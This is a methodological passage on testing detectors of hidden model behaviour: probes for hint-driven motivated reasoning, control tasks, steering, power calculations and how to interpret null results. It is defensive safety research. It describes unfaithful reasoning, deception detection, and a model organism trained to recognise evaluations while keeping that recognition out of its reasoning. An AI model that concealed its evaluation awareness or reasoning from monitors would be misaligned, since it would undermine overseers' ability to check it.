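A probe that does well in a fair test predicts the label from the model's activations better than the baselines do, but the model may not use that information. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes rely on play any causal role in motivated reasoning.

The probe can also be wrong about individual responses. When it disagrees with a detector, we should use the paired runs to determine which is right, rather than grade the detector by how closely it follows the probe. Grading against an imperfect measure can be misleading. For example, Angdembay and colleagues report that one signal had a correlation of 0.87 with the step-removal score supplied with *FaithCoT-Bench* but did no better than chance against the specialists' labels.

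A probe's performance isn't an upper limit on detection either. Another kind of probe may do better on the same activations, as linear probes did on Llama after the reasoning, and other tokens or layers may contain more information.

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it for every occurrence. The activations have no reason to encode these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

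| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| The same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The network's tiny advantage over the linear probe may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise.

We can't copy this control directly for hints. If each question gets a random label and the test questions are new, every probe will score about 0.5 on the control, however flexible it is. The random labels have to follow something that recurs in the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could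 score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

For hinted questions, we could shuffle the motivated and aligned labels within each of MMLU's 57 subjects and retrain the probe. If it scores 0.80 with the real labels and 0.70 with the shuffled ones, much of its success comes from recognising subjects in which the model is easy to sway.

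*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always treat a word such as "love" as one part of speech, although real text uses it as both a noun and a verb. The control may therefore be a rather trivial task that rewards pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A low selectivity score is a reason to investigate a probe further, but it doesn't by itself show that the probe has only memorised.

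Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. Angdembay and colleagues took the difference between the average unfaithful and faithful activations among Llama's incorrect answers, and added multiples of it as the model gave its answer. The largest multiple changed 22% of 51 answers, compared with 8% for a random direction of the same size. Steering the opposite way changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. They rightly call this weak evidence, since they tried only one random direction and the effect appeared only when they added the difference.

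Steering a motivated response away from hint reliance should restore the answer the model gives without the hint, and the same steering should not change aligned responses, so counting changed answers isn't enough. A detector that fails this test may still be useful, because it may detect a reliable by-product of the hint's influence. But it could stop working on a new kind of hint that lacks the by-product.

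### Building a test set that transfers

The paired test takes a lot of compute. One alternative is to instruct a model to produce motivated reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models maths problems with the correct answer and told them to write a convincing derivation of it. They then removed the instruction and trained probes to distinguish these derivations from genuine solutions that reached the same answers. The difference was significant in all seven models, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81 on held-out responses.

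They next checked whether these probes could detect the reasoning that specialists had called unfaithful, and did the same for probes trained on the hinted maths responses. These are Llama's AUROCs, averaged over all layers so that nobody has to pick one:

| Training cases | Specialists' labels, incorrect answers | Specialists' labels, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed derivations | 0.431 | 0.557 |
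| Hinted responses | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.555 |

Only the hinted responses transferred significantly, and only to incorrect answers. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because a probe using only the questions scored 0.413 on the same target. A classifier trained on the text of the hinted responses also failed to transfer.

The result is surprising because the probes were trained only on correct responses, since every hint in this set pointed to the correct answer, yet they transferred to responses that were all wrong. Angdembay and colleagues don't know what the two groups of responses have in common. The effect is small and depends on where the hinted responses come from. In Qwen, probes trained on hinted maths scored 0.484, while those trained on hinted logic questions scored 0.553, a result that Angdembay and colleagues treat as exploratory. In Llama, probes trained on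 the logic questions didn't transfer.

The specialists' labels don't measure hint reliance, though. Instructed derivations may be somewhat better stand-ins for hint reliance, since probes trained on either these derivations or the hinted responses and tested on the other set had AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.63. Those scores are still well below the ones within each set.

For anyone building a test set, the practical lesson is that cases which are easy to detect may be poor examples of the problem. Responses to real hints, labelled by paired runs, are a better choice than instructed derivations, and they should come from more than one subject. A detector should also face at least one set of cases that somebody else collected and labelled. The labels themselves need checking too. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation of *FaithCoT-Bench* had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect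 answers. Researchers who trusted it would have reversed the two groups in their results. (The documentation now gives the right codes.)

### A model trained to mark what it recognises

Some hidden properties have no paired test. For example, researchers can't remove part of a prompt, as they would delete a hint, to find out whether a model has recognised the prompt as a safety test. They can instead train a "model organism", a model with a known hidden property, and check whether detectors find the property.

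Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models put a section sign (§) in their replies whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training on edited examples taught the model not to mention evaluations or the sign in its reasoning, but still to print the sign in its reply. The presence or absence of the sign then serves as the model's own label for whether it believed it was being evaluated.

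The label mostly behaves as intended. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the sign appeared in less than 1% of replies on every benchmark. When the prompt said that it was, the rate on a set of harmful requests rose from 5.0% to 94.3%. But the sign stayed rare on tasks that required the model to act as an agent, even when the prompt said that it was being evaluated, so its absence on those tasks doesn't show that the model was unaware of being evaluated. The label mainly marks recognition of exam-like questions, since the sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written that the question looked like a test item, but not where it had suspected the user of testing it.

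Donnelly and colleagues fitted every detector on the original model, which had never learned what the sign means. They tried ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens's words, and an activation oracle. None of the probes had learned from the sign. Some came from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and others from reasoning in which the original model mentioned evaluation. These are the best AUROCs just before the reasoning began, on ordinary user requests (WildChat), reasoning problems (BBH) and two sets of prompts with cues that suggest a test:

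| Detector | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The controls make the medians' apparent advantage over chance less impressive. Donnelly and colleagues put twelve neutral directions through the same procedure for choosing a layer, and the 95th percentile of their scores was 0.692, above the best probe. The lens scored higher than 0.692, but its score is the best of 22, picked on these same four benchmarks. As a control for the oracle, they gave the original model, without the oracle's training, the same choice of questions and layers, and it reached 0.580. The BBH column is also unreliable, because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone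 predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

The standards above require a comparison with a probe trained on the sign itself, and that comparison is missing here. The probe would show how much information about the label these activations contain. Without it, we can't tell whether the detectors missed the information or whether there was little to find before the model started reasoning.

The controls would also work well in research on bias. A study of hints could score neutral directions, run an oracle without its training, and check whether the prompt's wording predicts the label. The AUROCs provide little evidence about hint reliance. Even a model trained to print a sign whenever it detected an expert's remark would only label whether a hint was present.

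Training a model to have a hidden bias also wouldn't show which of its decisions are biased. A model that secretly favours applicants of one religion will still approve many of them on their finances alone. As with any other model, we would need pairs of applications that differ only in religion to separate those approvals from the biased ones.

### Equal scores on different cases

Two detectors with the same AUROC may be right about different responses. Suppose each of two detectors flags 60 of 100 motivated responses and 20 of 100 aligned responses, which gives each an AUROC of 0.70. If they flag the same responses, using both is no better than using one.

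If their flags are instead independent within each group, they overlap like this:

| Flagged by | Motivated | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 36 | 4 |
| One detector | 48 | 32 |
| Neither | 16 | 64 |

Ranking the responses by their number of flags gives an AUROC of 0.79. A developer who needs to miss as little as possible could act on a flag from either detector, which catches 84 motivated responses but raises 36 false alarms. Acting only when both detectors flag a response catches 36, with four false alarms. Developers should measure the overlap separately in each group, because two good detectors will agree fairly often just by being right.

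Angdembay and colleagues found something close to this on Llama's 144 incorrect answers. GPT-4o-mini, reading the text, predicted the specialists' labels with an AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.656 for the probe. Their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.05), and averaging them on a common scale gave an AUROC of 0.699. The gain over GPT-4o-mini alone was significant (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), but they don't report a test of the smaller gain over the probe. A combination with fitted weights reached only 0.666.

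A detector that needs no labels could be worth running alongside a supervised probe that outscores it, if the two make mistakes on different responses. They are more likely to make the same mistakes when both partly measure how hard the question is.

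## What a null result shows

A detector gives a null result when it fails to separate motivated cases from aligned ones. In practice, this means that the confidence interval around its AUROC includes 0.5. It is tempting to conclude that the model contains no sign of the hint's influence, but there are at least five other ways to get such a score:

| Why the detector found nothing | How to check |
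|---|---|
| The hint didn't change the answers | Count how many answers flip in paired runs |
| The test was too small | Calculate its statistical power |
| The information is at another layer or token | Repeat the test across layers and tokens |
| The information is there, but other features are more prominent | Train a supervised probe on the same activations |
| The method picked it up, but whoever read its output missed it | Plant a signal and see whether the reader finds it |

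It makes sense to run these checks in this order. If the hint had no influence, there is no point in searching 32 layers for it, and a search over many layers with few cases will probably find a layer that seems to show an effect by chance.

### Hints that change few answers

The share of answers that flip depends heavily on the influence and the questions. In Sood's audit, it ranged from 6% to 47% for Gemma. At 6%, 200 trials contain about 12 motivated cases, far too few to test a detector. The rate can also differ between models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, warn that a test that works on one model may need manual checks, and perhaps changes, before use on another.

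A flip rate needs a baseline if the model picks tokens partly at random. Suppose 12% of answers switch to the hinted option when we add the hint, but 6% switch to that option when we ask again without it. Then about half of the responses labelled motivated switched by chance. If a detector ranks a truly motivated response above an aligned one 80% of the time, but a chance switch above an aligned one only 50% of the time, its measured AUROC is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the two flip rates were equal, even a perfect detector of reliance on the hint would score about 0.5.

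### How small an effect the test could find

Hanley and McNeil (1982), writing for radiologists, provided a quick way to estimate how much an AUROC varies by chance. For an AUROC of A on m motivated and n aligned cases, the standard error is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)}

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random motivated responses both score higher than a random aligned one. Q₂ estimates the chance that a random motivated response scores higher than two random aligned ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of A.

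Suppose a detector reaches 0.60 on 30 motivated and 70 aligned cases. Then Q₁ is 0.429, Q₂ is 0.45, and

SE = √[(0.24 + 29 × 0.069 + 69 × 0.09) / 2,100] = 0.063

The interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.72, so this is a null result. With 300 motivated and 700 aligned cases, the standard error falls to 0.020 and the interval narrows to about 0.56 to 0.64, so the same score is clear evidence that the detector does better than guessing.

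A power calculation is most useful before the experiment. If a detector's true AUROC is 0.60, a test with 30 motivated and 70 aligned cases will give a significant result only about 35% of the time. Researchers usually want at least 80%, the standard also used in *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Reaching 80% here takes roughly 95 motivated and 220 aligned cases.

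The formula seems to be a good approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it on forty datasets with a method that uses all the individual scores, and the two gave very similar results. The results differed most on datasets with only eight and sixteen positive cases.

The formula assumes independent cases, which is a more serious problem for research on hints. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* points out that such estimates may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. Several hinted versions of one question create the same problem. If each question supplies three motivated responses whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, then 300 responses give only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Once the data are collected, resampling whole questions gives a more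 accurate interval.

### Reporting what the null rules out

The upper end of a null result's confidence interval shows how good the detector could still be, which "the detector found nothing" leaves out. In the small test above, the true AUROC could be as high as 0.72. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that good would catch about 21% of motivated responses while wrongly flagging 5% of aligned ones. If another detector scores 0.52 on 300 motivated and 700 aligned cases, its interval ends at 0.56, which corresponds to catching about 8% at the same false-positive rate. Flagging at random would catch 5%. Both results are null, but only the large test gives a good reason to abandon its detector.

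Angdembay and colleagues follow this practice for the scores that failed on incorrect answers. The upper end of the interval for the step-removal score was 0.598, so they accept that they could have missed a modest effect. For a detector with no natural sign, the lower end matters too, because an effect could go in either direction.

More data will narrow the interval but won't create an effect that isn't there. When a pilot study shows a tiny difference between two probes, such as half a percentage point, Zhu and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison on several small samples. If the results are still almost indistinguishable, they recommend treating the probes as equal instead of collecting more data to separate them.

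### Other layers and tokens

A null result at one layer is weak evidence about the others. Mirtaheri and Belkin's reliance probes improved with depth in all three models, both before and after the reasoning, so a researcher who tested only early layers might have found little. The best layer also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In Qwen, the hinted letter was easiest to recover at layer 20, in the middle of the network, but the reliance probes did better in later layers. A researcher who chose a layer by how well it reveals the hint could therefore test for reliance at the wrong layer.

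Mirtaheri and Belkin tested up to 16 layers per model: the first three, the last three and ten spread evenly through the network. Testing 16 layers at five points in the reasoning would give 80 scores, and the permutation test from the previous section can correct for picking the best one. A cautious researcher would claim only that the whole search rules out scores above the highest upper limit among the 80 intervals.

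Even a search over every layer and token can miss information that is spread across tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer well only when they pooled all the tokens so far. A thorough search should include at least one probe that does this.

### Features hidden by stronger ones

If a supervised probe scores 0.80 on activations where an unsupervised detector scores 0.52, the activations contain readable information that the detector missed. The detector may have picked up a more prominent feature, just as the methods Farquhar and colleagues tested picked up Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

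When their scores are close, a probe can be significantly better than guessing and an unsupervised detector not, even if the difference between the two isn't significant. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review for medical researchers, gives a formula for comparing two AUROCs. To tell an AUROC of 0.60 from one of 0.70 with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about 240 motivated and 240 aligned cases for each detector. We usually need fewer cases if we score both detectors on the same responses, because chance then affects the two scores in similar ways.

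### Planted signals

A planted signal is one that researchers add themselves, so they know what the detector should find. If the detector misses it, a null result on real data can't rule out signals of that strength. Where to plant the signal depends on which part of the process we want to test.

We can test the reader by planting a signal in the text it receives. Sood planted a word, which the judge failed to use, and varied the share of swayed descriptions that contained it. Varying the share is a good idea because it can show how common a signal must be before the reader detects it. But the signal should resemble what the reader is meant to find. A sentence such as "the model would probably not have chosen D unaided", reworded each time, would be a fairer test than an unexplained word.

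To test the unsupervised method itself, we can plant the signal in the activations. We split the responses at random into two equal groups and push the groups apart along some direction by d standard deviations. If the activations follow a bell curve along that direction, a detector that reads it perfectly has

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A gap of 0.36 gives an AUROC of 0.60, a gap of 1 gives 0.76, and a gap of 4 gives 0.998. We then increase d until the unsupervised method finds the signal.

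Planting a signal can reveal a weakness that no power calculation would show. In the earlier example, the hinted letter has a variance of 9 along one direction. Suppose we plant a signal at right angles to it, where the variance is 1. Separating the groups by d raises that variance to 1 + d²/4. At d = 4 the variance is only 5, so the top principal component still tracks the letter, even though the planted signal separates the groups almost perfectly. The component switches to the planted signal only when d exceeds about 5.7. A null result from the top component would therefore rule out only signals larger than that, however many cases we tested.

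Hints also let researchers check their set-up, because they know which letter they put in the prompt. If a supervised probe can't recover that letter from any layer or token, they may have saved the wrong activations or mixed up the labels. Recovering the letter shows that the set-up can detect a hint, but the sign that the model relied on the hint may be much fainter.

### Combining the three results

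The paired runs, the supervised probe and the unsupervised detector are most informative when read together. In this table, "yes" means answers switch to the hinted option more often with the hint than on a rerun without it, and a detector "works" if its interval lies above 0.5.

| Does the hint change answers? | Supervised probe | Unsupervised detector | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
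| No | Fails | Fails | Nothing about either detector, since there was no reliance to find |
| No | Works | Works or fails | The probe detects something else, such as questions on which the model's answer is unstable |
| No | Fails | Works | The detector's score is probably luck, or it detects something other than reliance |
| Yes | Works | Works | The unsupervised detector may be useful, if it also beats baselines such as question difficulty |
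| Yes | Works | Fails | The activations contain a readable sign linked to reliance, which the unsupervised method or its reader missed |
| Yes | Fails | Works | The probe may have had too little training data or a narrower input, or the detector's score may be luck |
| Yes | Fails | Fails | Neither detector can read reliance from these activations well enough for this test to show it |

Even when the hint has no effect, a probe can work because the accidental flips aren't spread evenly across questions. They mostly come from questions where the model is uncertain, and the activations may well reflect that uncertainty. This is a good reason to measure the flip rate even when a detector appears to succeed.

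If the unsupervised detector works and the probe fails, the next step is to repeat both on new cases without changing any settings. The detector should work again if it found a real signal, but not if its first success came from a lucky choice of layer or sign.

### When answers change and both detectors fail

The null result in the last row is the hardest to interpret. It concerns only whether a detector can recognise reliance on the hint from the hinted run alone, using a rule that holds across many questions. Some internal trace of the hint's influence must still exist. If a model always picks the most probable token and answers B without the hint and D with it, its activations must have differed somewhere before the answer, because the weights were the same in both runs.

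Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says researchers have often taken a low score to mean that a model doesn't represent a property. But the score also depends on the probe and its training data. Belinkov recounts an argument that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. If there were no limit on the probe's complexity, a null result would be impossible. Activations from the first layers still contain the words of the prompt almost unchanged, so a sufficiently complex probe could reconstruct the question, delete the hint and run the model again. It would label every case correctly, but only by carrying out the paired test. A null result can therefore support the conclusion that a linear probe with 2,000 training examples can't read the information at these layers, but not that the information is absent.

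The number of training examples matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 40,000 examples to come within five percentage points of the best possible accuracy. This figure is a weaker guarantee than it appears because their calculation miscounts the possible probes. It multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each weight can take, when it should raise the number of values to the power of the number of weights. The sample sizes their method recommends did give enough power in their own experiments, so the method may still be a useful rule of thumb.

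A probe may also fail because it learned the wrong thing from its training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) documents this failure in probes for harmful requests. One probe on Gemma-3-4b-it correctly classified 98.8% of prompts from the same source as its training data, but flagged only 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different dataset. That was slightly lower than the 9.4% it wrongly flagged in a set of harmless prompts. The researchers concluded that the original success may have come from superficial patterns in the prompts. They proposed comparing such probes with a simple classifier that uses only words and short phrases, since similar scores would suggest that the probes rely on similar patterns.

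A probe trained on hints in expert remarks can fail on hints in metadata tags, even if the activations contain a clear sign that the model relied on the tags. Before treating this failure as evidence about the model, we should train a new probe on the cases where the first one failed.

Even a well-trained probe works only if the motivated cases have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this point about strategic deception, in which a system deliberately causes a false belief to achieve some outcome. They imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies might look deceptive, but nothing in the table's internal codes would mark them as deceptive. Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each one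 by searching through possible moves, without any internal feature for "discovered attack".

A model might use different kinds of hint in different ways. For example, it might copy the letter from a metadata tag but let an expert's remark shift which facts it recalls. Suppose that, along some direction, motivated responses lie at +1 for expert hints and −1 for metadata hints, while all aligned responses lie at 0. A score along that direction would separate motivated from aligned responses perfectly within each kind of hint, once we chose the right sign, but its AUROC would be 0.5 if we pooled the two kinds. Training separate probes for each kind of hint, or for each subject, would reveal this.

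Motivated and aligned responses may also be hard to separate because the hint changed what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity, and they suggest that the prompt changed its belief about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it claimed to be Qwen, and a lie detector should not have flagged it. An expert's remark might likewise lead a model to represent D as correct, and a detector looking for a conflict between the answer the model represents as correct and the answer it writes would then find none.

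Patching doesn't depend on a shared pattern, so it can locate the hint's influence in a single response even when no classifier can recognise that influence across questions. We copy activations from the run without the hint into the hinted run, one layer and token at a time. If the answer changes from D back to B, and copying activations from unrelated questions doesn't have the same effect, that position probably carried some of the hint's influence. However, patching requires the run without the hint, so it can't replace the detector that failed.
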